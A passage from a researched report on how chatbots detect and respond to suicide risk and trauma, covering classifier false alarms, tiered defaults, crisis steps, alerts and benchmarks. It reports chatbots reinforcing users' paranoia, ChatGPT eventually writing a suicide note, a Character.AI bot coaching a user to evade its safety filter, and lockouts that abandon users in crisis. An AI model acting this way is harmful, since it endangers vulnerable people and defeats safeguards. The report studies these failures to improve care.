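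Later posts from the company update the number of users but not the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million users a week in February, and OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reported a total of 1.2 billion in October. If that total is also weekly and the share is still 0.15%, about 1.8 million people a week now show these signs. But newer models and a broader user base may have raised or lowered the share.

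These figures measure what people reveal to ChatGPT, not how many are ill or suicidal. The 0.15% leaves out someone who is planning suicide but asks only for recipes, and it might include a novelist researching a character. The share could also be very different for a companion app than for a general assistant.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When a danger is rare, most of the alarms from even a good classifier are false. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores a million users. The table shows the results if 0.15% of them are at risk, as in OpenAI's estimate, and if 5% are, which might be true of people who have just written that they feel hopeless.

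| | 0.15% at risk | 5% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 45,000 |
| At risk and missed | 150 | 5,000 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 | 9,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 83% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. In the first column, nearly everyone is safe, so the 1% of safe people it flags by mistake greatly outnumber the people in danger. Scoring single messages makes this worse. If 0.05% of messages show signs of risk, only about 4% of flags are correct.

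A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct, but it misses more people. If it raised specificity to 99.9% and lowered sensitivity to 60%, almost half of the flags in the first column would be correct, but the classifier would miss 600 people instead of 150.

Asking users works better than adjusting the threshold because their answers add information. Suppose the chatbot asks all 11,335 people flagged in the first column whether they are thinking about suicide, and 70% of those at risk say yes, along with 2% of the others. About 83% of the people who say yes are at risk. About 4% of those who say no are also at risk, roughly 26 times the share among all users, so the chatbot should stay alert to risk after a "no".

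With 12% of flags correct, there are more than seven false alarms for each correct flag. An automatic response is therefore worthwhile only if it helps each person in danger more than seven times as much as it harms each person flagged by mistake. A softer tone or a short question easily meets this standard. A weak signal alone does not justify locking the account or reporting the user to the police or a relative.

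False alarms will probably not fall evenly on all users. Survivors often write about violence, fear and wanting to disappear, so a classifier with 99% specificity overall may have much lower specificity for them. A woman describing an old assault could be locked out halfway through because her words resemble those of someone in immediate danger, and she might well conclude that she had broken a rule by telling her story.

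### Slow drift

A user can be in danger without ever sending an alarming message. For example, Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs. They compare it to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

The loop begins with ordinary tendencies. People prefer information that supports their existing beliefs, and chatbots tend to agree with users and adapt to the conversation so far. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. Because the conversation now includes that firmer statement, the chatbot's next reply is likely to go further too. If he is also withdrawing from other people, he has fewer chances to hear a different view.

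Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this with simulated conversations. One copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini played an employee whose team had not invited him to lunch, and another played the chatbot. The employees started with different levels of paranoia, and each chatbot had one of six personalities, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

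Across 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the employee (a coefficient of 0.37). The employee's paranoia predicted the chatbot's slightly more strongly (0.45). Both estimates control for how paranoid each side had already been.

This shows that language models can shift each other's responses in the same direction, but not that people respond this way. The researchers had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Two of the researchers say they have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics, although such cases can't establish that a chatbot caused the illness. The team calls much of its account speculative.

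Drift is a particular concern for trauma survivors because PTSD can involve constant alertness to danger. Suppose a woman who has left a violent partner tells a chatbot that a neighbour stared at her. A week later, she says he always seems to be at home when she is. After a month, she no longer uses her front door. A classifier built to detect suicide or violence would probably flag none of these messages, although together they show that she is increasingly restricting her daily life.

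A user who believes her neighbour is stalking her may be right. Neither the classifier nor the chatbot can tell, so the chatbot shouldn't dismiss her fear or confirm her explanation. It can ask what she has seen and what would help her feel safer, and mention that a local domestic violence service can help her judge the risk.

The company can look for drift in the chatbot's own replies. For example, the chatbot might tell a user in the first week that her neighbour's stare could mean many things, and in the fourth that the neighbour is clearly watching her. If she has reported nothing new to support that certainty, the chatbot has drifted. This check requires no judgement about the user's mental health, but it is based only on principle.

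Current safeguards have trouble with such cases. Dohnány and colleagues argue that classifiers catch openly harmful messages but are relatively insensitive to gradual changes in an interaction. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as an area where its safeguards needed strengthening, and the company later reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. Its safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would probably not cover the neighbour story.

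### Universal precaution or detection

Because detection is so unreliable, one option is universal precaution, which means treating every user with the same care. This protects people who give no sign of trauma, including the many who don't know they may have PTSD.

Universal precaution also avoids profiling. A company that infers depression from a user's late nights and short replies has created health information that the user never gave it. That information may be wrong. It could also leak, or the company could be tempted to use it for advertising, as the cases against BetterHelp and Cerebral suggest. If users learn that a sad message may start an investigation, some will stop writing such messages, and the company will lose its best sign of vulnerability.

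Stigma is a further risk. Dohnány and colleagues note that language models absorb prejudice about mental illness from their training text. A note of "possible psychosis" might therefore lead the model to respond sceptically to a user who reports a real assault. Even without such a note, a user may notice that the chatbot has started to treat her as fragile. Nobody appears to have tested how survivors react to this, but the experiments on trigger warnings give some reason not to keep reminding people of their trauma.

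Those who favour detection argue that general courtesy can't address some dangers. If someone has made a plan to die, a chatbot that is equally gentle with everyone may keep chatting kindly with him until he carries it out. The right reply can also depend on what the chatbot knows about the user. It should help most people who ask about writing a will without further questions, but it should ask questions first if the user has spent an hour explaining that his family would be better off without him.

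Applying every protection to everyone also has drawbacks. If each conversation began with a question about suicide, users would soon answer it without reading. A ban on all violent fiction would frustrate many people to protect a few. Dohnány and colleagues expect people who are already vulnerable to face the greatest risk, and suggest safeguards that adjust when a system detects signs of vulnerability. They have not tested this proposal.

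Protecting everyone by default conflicts less than it first appears with responding to signs of vulnerability, because the two approaches suit different protections. Users lose almost nothing when a chatbot leaves out graphic detail they didn't request, so everyone should get that protection. Interrupting a conversation is more disruptive, so the chatbot needs a reason to do it, such as a sign that the user is vulnerable. Detection is most dangerous if a company uses it to decide who deserves basic care, because everyone the classifier misses then gets less care.

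A system has to scan everyone's messages to find the few people in danger, and this intrudes on users' privacy. But a company can discard each message's risk score after responding, which is much less intrusive than keeping a record of how vulnerable each user seems.

### A tiered default

By default, a chatbot should take the same basic care with everyone and add stronger measures only as the evidence of danger becomes stronger.

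| Tier | What triggers it | Default behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Nothing | The chatbot leaves out unrequested graphic detail, lets the user set the pace and doesn't confirm guesses about other people | Transferred for some parts, principle only for others |
| Weak signal | Tone, late hours or a long session | It slows down, shortens its replies or offers a break | Principle only; break reminders have weak direct evidence |
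| Several signals or an ambiguous statement | "I can't do this any more", after days of low mood | It asks one plain question about what the user means | Principle only |
| Strong signal | A clear statement of intent, or a "yes" to the question | It follows the company's crisis procedure | Differs for each step of the procedure |

Predicted age is separate from these tiers, since being a minor is not a sign of distress. When a user's age is uncertain, the system can apply the protections for minors and offer adults a quick way to remove them, as OpenAI does.

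In the second tier, the chatbot should adjust its behaviour without announcing that it has noticed something wrong. If a man's replies become short at two in the morning, it can write less and say, "We can leave this here for tonight if you like." He loses nothing if he was only tired. The adjustment should end with the conversation, because one bad night is weak evidence of how he will be the following week.

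Break reminders are among the few mild responses with any data on their effects. OpenAI made them more frequent for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT, and according to 凤凰网, the company found that nearly half of those who saw one paused or left within five minutes. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have left anyway. Session length alone triggers the reminder, so it may interrupt a teenager who is revising for an exam. Fewer than 2% of teenage users have sessions longer than three hours.

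The calculation above matters most in the third tier. The question should be short and refer to the user's own words, such as "When you say you can't do this any more, do you mean the job, or are you thinking about ending your life?" If the user means the job, the chatbot should believe them and return to that subject, while staying alert for the rest of the conversation.

The company should have stronger evidence than a classifier's score and, where possible, the user's advance permission before it tells anyone outside the conversation that a user may be vulnerable. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which an adult user can choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. When the classifier detects this danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained reviewers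 then decide whether to do so. The notification gives the general reason but no part of the conversation.

Choosing the contact beforehand lets a survivor leave out a relative who hurt her. The review should remove many false alarms, but it requires enough reviewers, and those strangers have to read her messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to check. The illustrative classifier would flag about 11,000 people in every million, or more than 13 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, so a company has to greatly reduce the number of flags before people can review them.

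The company should explain in its opening notice that software looks for signs of danger and what may happen when it finds them. It should keep these signs out of the chatbot's ordinary memory and never use them for advertising or to encourage longer sessions. OpenAI's internal tests provide direct evidence that context from earlier messages improves replies in dangerous situations. But no study has compared the tiered arrangement as a whole with universal precaution alone, so the case for it rests only on principle.

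## Acting on signs of crisis

When a user may be suicidal, the chatbot has to ask about suicidal thoughts, respond to the answer, offer a way to reach a person, decide whether to keep talking, and follow up later. Researchers have studied the first step thoroughly, though not with chatbots. Current chatbots differ most in the later steps, where there is less evidence to guide them.

### Asking directly

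Many people worry that asking about suicide could put the idea into someone's head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which a third of 103 family doctors in England thought such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm. None of the 13 papers it reviews found a statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts. In the largest experiment, 1,172 high-school students answered questions about suicide and 1,170 did not. Two days later, those who had answered them were less distressed than the others.

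A later analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), pooled 13 articles and also found no significant harm. The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* summarises another, larger analysis of 13,192 people, in which neither distress nor suicidal thoughts increased. People exposed to suicide-related content reported fewer suicide attempts afterwards. That content included information and discussions as well as questions, so a single question may not have this benefit.

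The average effect of asking about suicide can hide harm to a few people. Dazzi and colleagues report that, among 63 people interviewed who had a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts, 57% felt better afterwards and 22% felt worse, mostly because the interview reminded them of their difficulties. A letter in reply, *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, objects that researchers can never rule out harm to a particular participant. Single trials can also miss moderate effects. Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine, summarises a trial in which 28.0% of the people asked about suicide later felt that life was not worth living, compared with 24.1% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could reliably detect only increases of 50% or more.

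The pooled results are reassuring enough to justify asking directly about suicide by default when a user has given a reason for concern. However, the studies had ethical approval and usually safeguards, so applying their results to chatbots is an extrapolation. The question should be plain, such as "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A question like "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" invites the user to say no.

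### Responding to the answer

A user who answers "yes" when asked about suicidal thoughts may wish to be dead, be thinking of killing themselves, or intend to act, which clinical scales treat as distinct. The chatbot should ask whether they might act on the thoughts today. If they might, it should immediately give the emergency number and encourage them to get near another person.

Otherwise, the chatbot should keep the conversation on the suicidal thoughts before trying to solve the user's other problems. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, told NPR that she would ask what the thoughts had been like that day and what had happened just before the first one. These questions are safer than asking for details of an old trauma because they concern the present danger, and answering them helps the user recognise what sets the thoughts off.

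A user who answers "no" when asked about suicidal thoughts may still be at risk. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. The assessments may still have been useful, because most patients are at low risk and many deaths will occur in that group even if the assessments are fairly good.

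The chatbot also has to distinguish a disclosure of suicidal thoughts from a request for information about methods. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) found that the internal mechanism that makes language models refuse requests in general also contributes to their refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts. A chatbot should refuse to give information about methods, but it can keep talking to the person who asked.

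Once the immediate danger has passed, the chatbot can help the user make a safety plan for the next crisis. The plan is a short list of their warning signs, things that help, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. Over six months, 3.0% of those who made a plan and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The researchers did not randomize patients, and the calls may have helped as much as the plan. In a randomized trial of 97 US soldiers by Bryan and colleagues (2017), about 5% of those who made a similar plan attempted suicide within six months, compared with 19% of those who only promised to stay safe, but there were only a handful of attempts in total.

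In these studies, a clinician helped each person write the plan. ReachMD's *Chat-based Crisis Response Planning Shows Promise for Preventing Teen Suicide* (2026) describes a pilot that used short chat sessions with adolescents, but it gives no figures on whether the plans prevented suicidal behaviour. A chatbot should therefore build the plan with the user one question at a time. If it sends a finished list of coping strategies, the user may not read it.

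### Offering a route to a person

Crisis lines probably save lives, although their effect is hard to measure. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* reports on a 2026 study of 988, the US call-and-text crisis line. A researcher quoted in Scientific American cautions that states with higher 988 use may also do more to prevent suicide in other ways.

Crisis lines can also lead people to further care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* includes a study in which 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers who received a referral later used mental health care. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, 48.6% of 247 young people said they had contacted the service or person their counsellor recommended. Both groups had already talked to a human counsellor, so fewer people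 will probably follow a chatbot's referral.

Many people hesitate to contact crisis services. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* found that 71.5% of survey respondents would use 988 after reading about it. But 87.1% had at least one concern, such as police involvement or forced hospitalisation, and people with suicidal thoughts were much less willing to use it. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of chatbot refusals, avoided 988 because it had once checked her location. Location checks alone could deter a survivor whose abuser tracked her phone.

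No study appears to show how often people take up referrals from today's language-model chatbots, but researchers have tested simpler automated tools. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) tried a scripted tool with 74 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. It asked what was stopping them from using crisis services and tried to correct misconceptions. The tool appeared 221 times to 36 people, who usually responded, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. The most common reasons were that they thought it wouldn't help, wanted to handle things alone or found it too much effort. The tool also appeared at quite low levels of suicidal intent, so many of them may not have needed a crisis line at the time.

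An earlier trial of the same approach found a 23% increase in the use of crisis services, but a larger test found no clear difference. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who said they were unlikely to contact the Dutch helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a message addressing that reason, and the others read standard advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message and 35.7% of those given standard advice clicked through to the helpline.

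Both figures are still much higher than the usual rate, with fewer than 10% of people who take the helpline's self-test going on to its contact page. Participants had volunteered for a study, which may explain some of the gap, but everyone also had to choose between an "exit" button and a "helpline" button at the end. A chatbot can similarly offer a button that opens a call or text directly. It can also ask what would make contacting someone hard. If the user fears the police, a friend or a doctor's appointment may suit her better. Offering a choice respects her judgement, even though the evidence for tailored persuasion is mixed.

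### How current models respond

Chatbots' first replies to signs of crisis have improved. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2025 study found that none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested 17 newer chatbots with 2,550 scripted conversations (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). The chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations and asked about the user's safety in 72.6%.

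The simulated user then refused help, for example by writing "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." She refused again each time the chatbot recommended help, up to ten times, and afterwards changed the subject to medieval history. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten.

| Chatbot | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Replies after a refusal that offered to keep talking | Conversations that returned to the referral after the subject changed |
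|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help after the user refused it, but didn't check whether she was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted her refusal and kept asking about her safety, then usually mentioned outside help again later. Either approach could fail a user, who might stop reading after the fifth identical referral or take a chatbot's quick acceptance of a refusal as agreement that nobody else can help. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support.

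Only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. In all five pairs of consecutive chatbot versions, the newer one stopped urging outside help sooner. Nepal and colleagues don't know how persistent a chatbot should be, and a scripted user can't show which approach would have led a real person to accept help.

Models also respond less well when the signs are spread across a conversation. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers in London to write nine versions of an everyday 21-message conversation. In each, a user asks for help with tasks such as cooking while mentioning five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs appear either together in the last message or one at a time. Two of the support workers had decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, from gently suggesting support to setting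 the task aside.

| Model | Met the standard when the signs came together | Met the standard when they were spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The low scores don't mean the models usually ignored the user. GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers wanted a stronger response in eight of the nine scenarios. A stronger response isn't always better for a survivor who wants to set her own pace, and the scale did not measure tone. A Claude model graded the replies and might have favoured the other Claude models, although its grades closely matched a researcher's on 80 of them. The drop between the two columns is harder to dismiss, because the user had disclosed essentially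 the same things in both. None of the signs was an explicit statement about suicide, so the scores don't show how these models would respond to one.

Both studies tested the models without the extra instructions and classifiers that finished products may have. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) instead tested deployed chatbots with a simulated suicidal teenage girl. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the risk in her first message, but Gemini later called her wish to escape through suicide a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Warm replies can also be harmful. In one conversation the study describes, a chatbot's emotional closeness deepened the user's dependence and made suicidal thoughts seem normal.

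### Stopping or staying

Companies can choose among three defaults once a crisis is apparent, and Hepburn saw versions of all three in June 2025 (*The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*). Character.AI stopped the conversation when users wrote certain words, such as "suicide", and showed a "help is available" button. Users could continue only if they avoided those words. General assistants gave the 988 number and let the user continue, and ChatGPT and Claude also asked a follow-up question. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from a Dartmouth research team, kept talking and showed a button that connected users directly to crisis services, while a staff member called or texted them.

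| Default | Safety | Trust | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the chat on certain words | The model can't say anything harmful, but the user may be left alone and danger phrased differently gets through | She may feel that she has said something forbidden | She has to drop the subject to keep talking |
| Show a hotline and carry on | She has the number, but may not use it | A standard message can seem like a brush-off | She can ignore it |
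| Stay and work towards human help | The chatbot can learn more about the danger, but has more chances to make a mistake | She is less likely to feel abandoned | She can refuse one kind of help and consider another |

The argument for ending the chat is that models are unreliable. Peart and colleagues cite a British poll in which 11% of people who used chatbots for their mental health said they had received harmful information about suicide. A fixed message can't give such information. But Character.AI's filter did not react when Hepburn typed that she was overwhelmed and having "thoughts of not wanting to be here". A chatbot on the platform advised her to rephrase her thoughts to avoid triggering the filter. With a lockout like this, people can learn to hide the clearest sign that they are in danger.

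Cutting off a user in crisis may hurt them. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects accounts from users who felt rejected by scripted refusals, and argues that being cut off could leave someone in severe distress isolated. Clinicians interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* saw the same danger in redirecting users. To a trauma survivor, the chatbot's withdrawal may resemble the way a friend backed away when she disclosed an assault. These reports are direct evidence of how people feel, but they can't show whether lockouts lead to more suicide attempts.

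Showing a hotline number and continuing the conversation is better, and state laws already require some companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. But the company may treat that message as the end of its responsibility. If the chatbot then goes straight back to planning dinner, it has still not responded to what the user said.

The best default is to keep talking with the user while working towards human help. Therabot's results offer some support for this, as participants' depression symptoms fell by about 51% over four weeks. However, that figure reflects the whole app, including staff review of its messages, and doesn't show that its crisis procedure prevents suicide. A company without such staff should not imply that anyone is monitoring conversations. It also needs a fallback for when the model starts to agree that the user is hopeless, such as moving the conversation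 to a safer model, as OpenAI does with some conversations, without closing the chat.

### Following up

A suicidal person may feel better by the end of a conversation and worse the next day. Dazzi and colleagues describe a trial with 605 people who had attempted suicide. Those whom staff phoned a month later were significantly less likely to attempt suicide again over 13 months than those who received no call. This supports follow-up by a person, but we don't know whether a chatbot's message has any such effect.

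By default, the chatbot should agree on a follow-up with the user before the conversation ends, for example by asking, "Can I ask how you're doing next time?" If the user agrees, it should ask once when she returns and then let her talk about something else. It should not mention suicide in notifications that appear on a locked phone, because a partner or parent might read them. With the user's permission, the company can keep the safety plan where she can find it and delete any other record of the crisis after a limited time.

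### Should the system alert someone?

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025 after telling ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her family, therapist or best friend. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop, and Rottenberg's mother shared them with NPR. Rottenberg used ChatGPT mostly for tasks such as recipes and job applications, but she had also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her bravery and sent a six-step list that included seeing a professional and calling 988. Nobody knows whether she called. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time.

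The argument for an alert is unusually strong in this case because it might have reached people who were able and eager to help. Rottenberg was living with her parents, who had found her a therapist, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Suicide researchers also accept a similar duty to act. Coppersmith and colleagues cite a panel of 24 experts who almost unanimously agreed that researchers should contact participants whose answers show a high risk, though the panel made an exception for anonymous studies.

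The main argument against alerts is that people may stop confiding in a chatbot that can report them. Coppersmith and colleagues raise this concern about researchers' phone calls, although the evidence on whether people hide their thoughts is mixed. Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, might not see such silence as a loss, because she believes her daughter would have told the people around her more if she hadn't had the chatbot. Her daughter might equally have told nobody, and one case is not enough to settle the question.

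Automatically alerting a relative would be dangerous in some families, because the system could notify the person who abused the user. Most alerts from a classifier may also be false alarms. Sending the police could confirm a survivor's fear that asking for help means losing control.

ChatGPT could have done more to help Rottenberg without alerting anyone. Whiteside thinks it should have explored why she did not want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do so. Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, points out that it never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide. A chatbot can do both by default.

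OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026, more than a year after Rottenberg's death. The chosen person has to accept the role, and ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out to that person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users can easily avoid the feature by opening another account, and that a declined invitation could add to the user's stress. OpenAI gave NPR no figures on how many people use the feature.

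Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation. If the user agreed, this would avoid involving a relative, and the user wouldn't have to start again on a hotline. The obstacle is having enough trained people. PBS reports that 988 expects 11 million contacts in the 2027 fiscal year, while more than a million ChatGPT users worldwide show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

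For adults, the better default is an alert that the user agreed to in advance, that a person reviews, and that goes only to someone the user chose. The app should ask people to decide while they are calm, with nothing pre-selected, since few will look for the setting during a crisis. The argument for alerting someone is stronger for minors, who depend on adults to arrange their care. But a parent may be the source of the danger, so a teenager should be able to name another adult. These recommendations are based only on principle.

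### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that the company broke consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. They also claim that ChatGPT encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends, which, if true, would steer them away from human help.

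The courts have not ruled on these allegations. In its reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI says that it has "built industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards with experts' help, but that no system can be perfect. It also says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is safer.

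### A default crisis procedure

| Step | Default | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Ask plainly about suicide when there is reason for concern | Transferred and fairly strong that asking does no harm on average |
| Respond | Ask about the thoughts and whether the user might act today | Principle only |
| Plan | Build a short safety plan with the user once the immediate danger has passed | Transferred from plans made with clinicians |
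| Offer a route | Give a direct link to a crisis line, ask what would make using it hard, and offer alternatives | Transferred, with mixed results |
| Stay | Keep talking after a refusal and return to human help later | Direct evidence that lockouts can feel like rejection; no trial of safety |
| Follow up | Agree on a check-in before the user leaves | Transferred from phone calls by staff |
| Alert | Contact only someone the adult user chose in advance, after a person has reviewed the case | Principle only |

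## Testing whether the defaults work

Many of the defaults recommended so far are based only on principle, so a company that adopts them still has to find out whether they help. The cheapest way to do so is to ask users. The preprint *Trauma-Informed Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Lu, Guha and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 606 people recruited from a crowd-work site, social media and a patient portal. It found that 92.9% saw their chatbot as trauma-informed and 84.5% were satisfied with it.

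The team then used factor analysis, which finds questions that each person tends to answer similarly, and identified five groups: trust and transparency, data safety, empowerment, peer support, and cultural sensitivity. These differ from SAMHSA's six principles in that collaboration has no group of its own and the only group with safety in its name is about data. People who trusted their chatbot had about four times the odds of calling it trauma-informed, while those who used it mainly for convenience had a third of the odds.

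The scale can show a company what its users notice, but not whether the chatbot leaves them better or worse off. Lu and colleagues did not measure whether symptoms or distress changed. People the chatbot hurt may have stopped using it and never seen the survey, and those who stayed can't compare its replies with ones they didn't get. Liking a feature also doesn't mean it helps, since large majorities like trigger warnings, which do not reduce distress. The score of 92.9% leaves little room for a better design to improve on it.

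### Written cases scored by clinicians

A company can instead write a set of messages, collect the chatbot's replies and have clinicians score them without knowing which model wrote each one. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, did this with 360 replies from four models. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists scored every reply on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and severity of potential harm.

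The psychiatrists agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 threshold for fair agreement. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. On the scale for boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 because they didn't remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, so an average of their scores represents neither view.

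Narrower questions work better. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, in which the rater answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. Clinicians using an earlier version reached an agreement of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two psychiatrists above would probably give the same answer to "Does the reply say that the chatbot is an AI?", and the company could then decide openly whether it wants the chatbot to remind users of this.

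A test of trauma-informed defaults could check whether the chatbot asked for unnecessary details about the event or gave unsolicited advice. Whether the reply was empathic is much harder to score. In *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) applied their checklist to Woebot and had trouble assessing both empathy and transparency. Benchmarks also define such terms differently (*CARE-MH*, 2026), so empathy scores from different tests may not measure the same thing.

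### Simulated users

Testing single replies misses chatbots that start well and then drift, so VERA-MH uses simulated users like those described earlier. It now has 100 of them, up from ten, and a tenth have no suicide risk. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns, and a second model grades the transcripts. The early simulated users wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, so Belli and colleagues told them to write as their character would and to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful.

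*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It tested 125 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning setting on the same 200 cases, including domestic violence and cases with no risk. Scores for handling risk ran from 52 to 96 out of 100, with Claude Fable 5 highest. Nearly every chatbot scored close to 100 for clinical judgement, but scores for exploring the risk averaged 80 and went as low as 22, so a reply can evidently sound caring without establishing whether the user is safe.

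Researchers can also use simulated users to test a default directly. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, with and without an instruction that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to avoid romance and emotional dependence. The instruction lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots still failed the criterion on diagnosing mental illness in 60% of cases where it applied.

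In K-Bench, by contrast, a therapeutic instruction raised the risk score in 24 of 61 matched comparisons and lowered it in 37. One likely reason for the difference is that the teenage instruction named specific behaviours that the test also scored. Telling a model to "be trauma-informed" may therefore achieve less than telling it not to ask for details of an assault, and the effect needs checking on each model.

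Mock and colleagues also copied conversations at a decisive moment and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager accepted a chatbot's refusal in one copy and pushed back in another. Without the added instruction, pushing back raised the failure rate on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points. A company could test a stop signal the same way, by copying a role-play just before a violent scene and having the user type "pause" in only one copy.

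A chatbot can score well on safety without being trauma-informed. Some chatbots in SAFE-Teen save their reasoning, and when these chatbots skipped or delayed a required step, the recorded reason was almost always that the teenager had refused help. The grader marked 68% of those replies as failures. That grading may be right for a 14-year-old who is harming herself, but a test for adult survivors might instead penalise a chatbot for repeating an offer the survivor had already declined.

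Tests with simulated survivors also have limits. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, found that concerning behaviour increased over the course of 810 conversations, but none of their five types of vulnerable user had PTSD. Vowels and colleagues showed that their simulated patients wrote much like real users, but the real conversations came from a study that had excluded people at risk. Since a reply can't retraumatize a language model, such tests measure the chatbot's behaviour but not its effect on a person.

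### Automated graders

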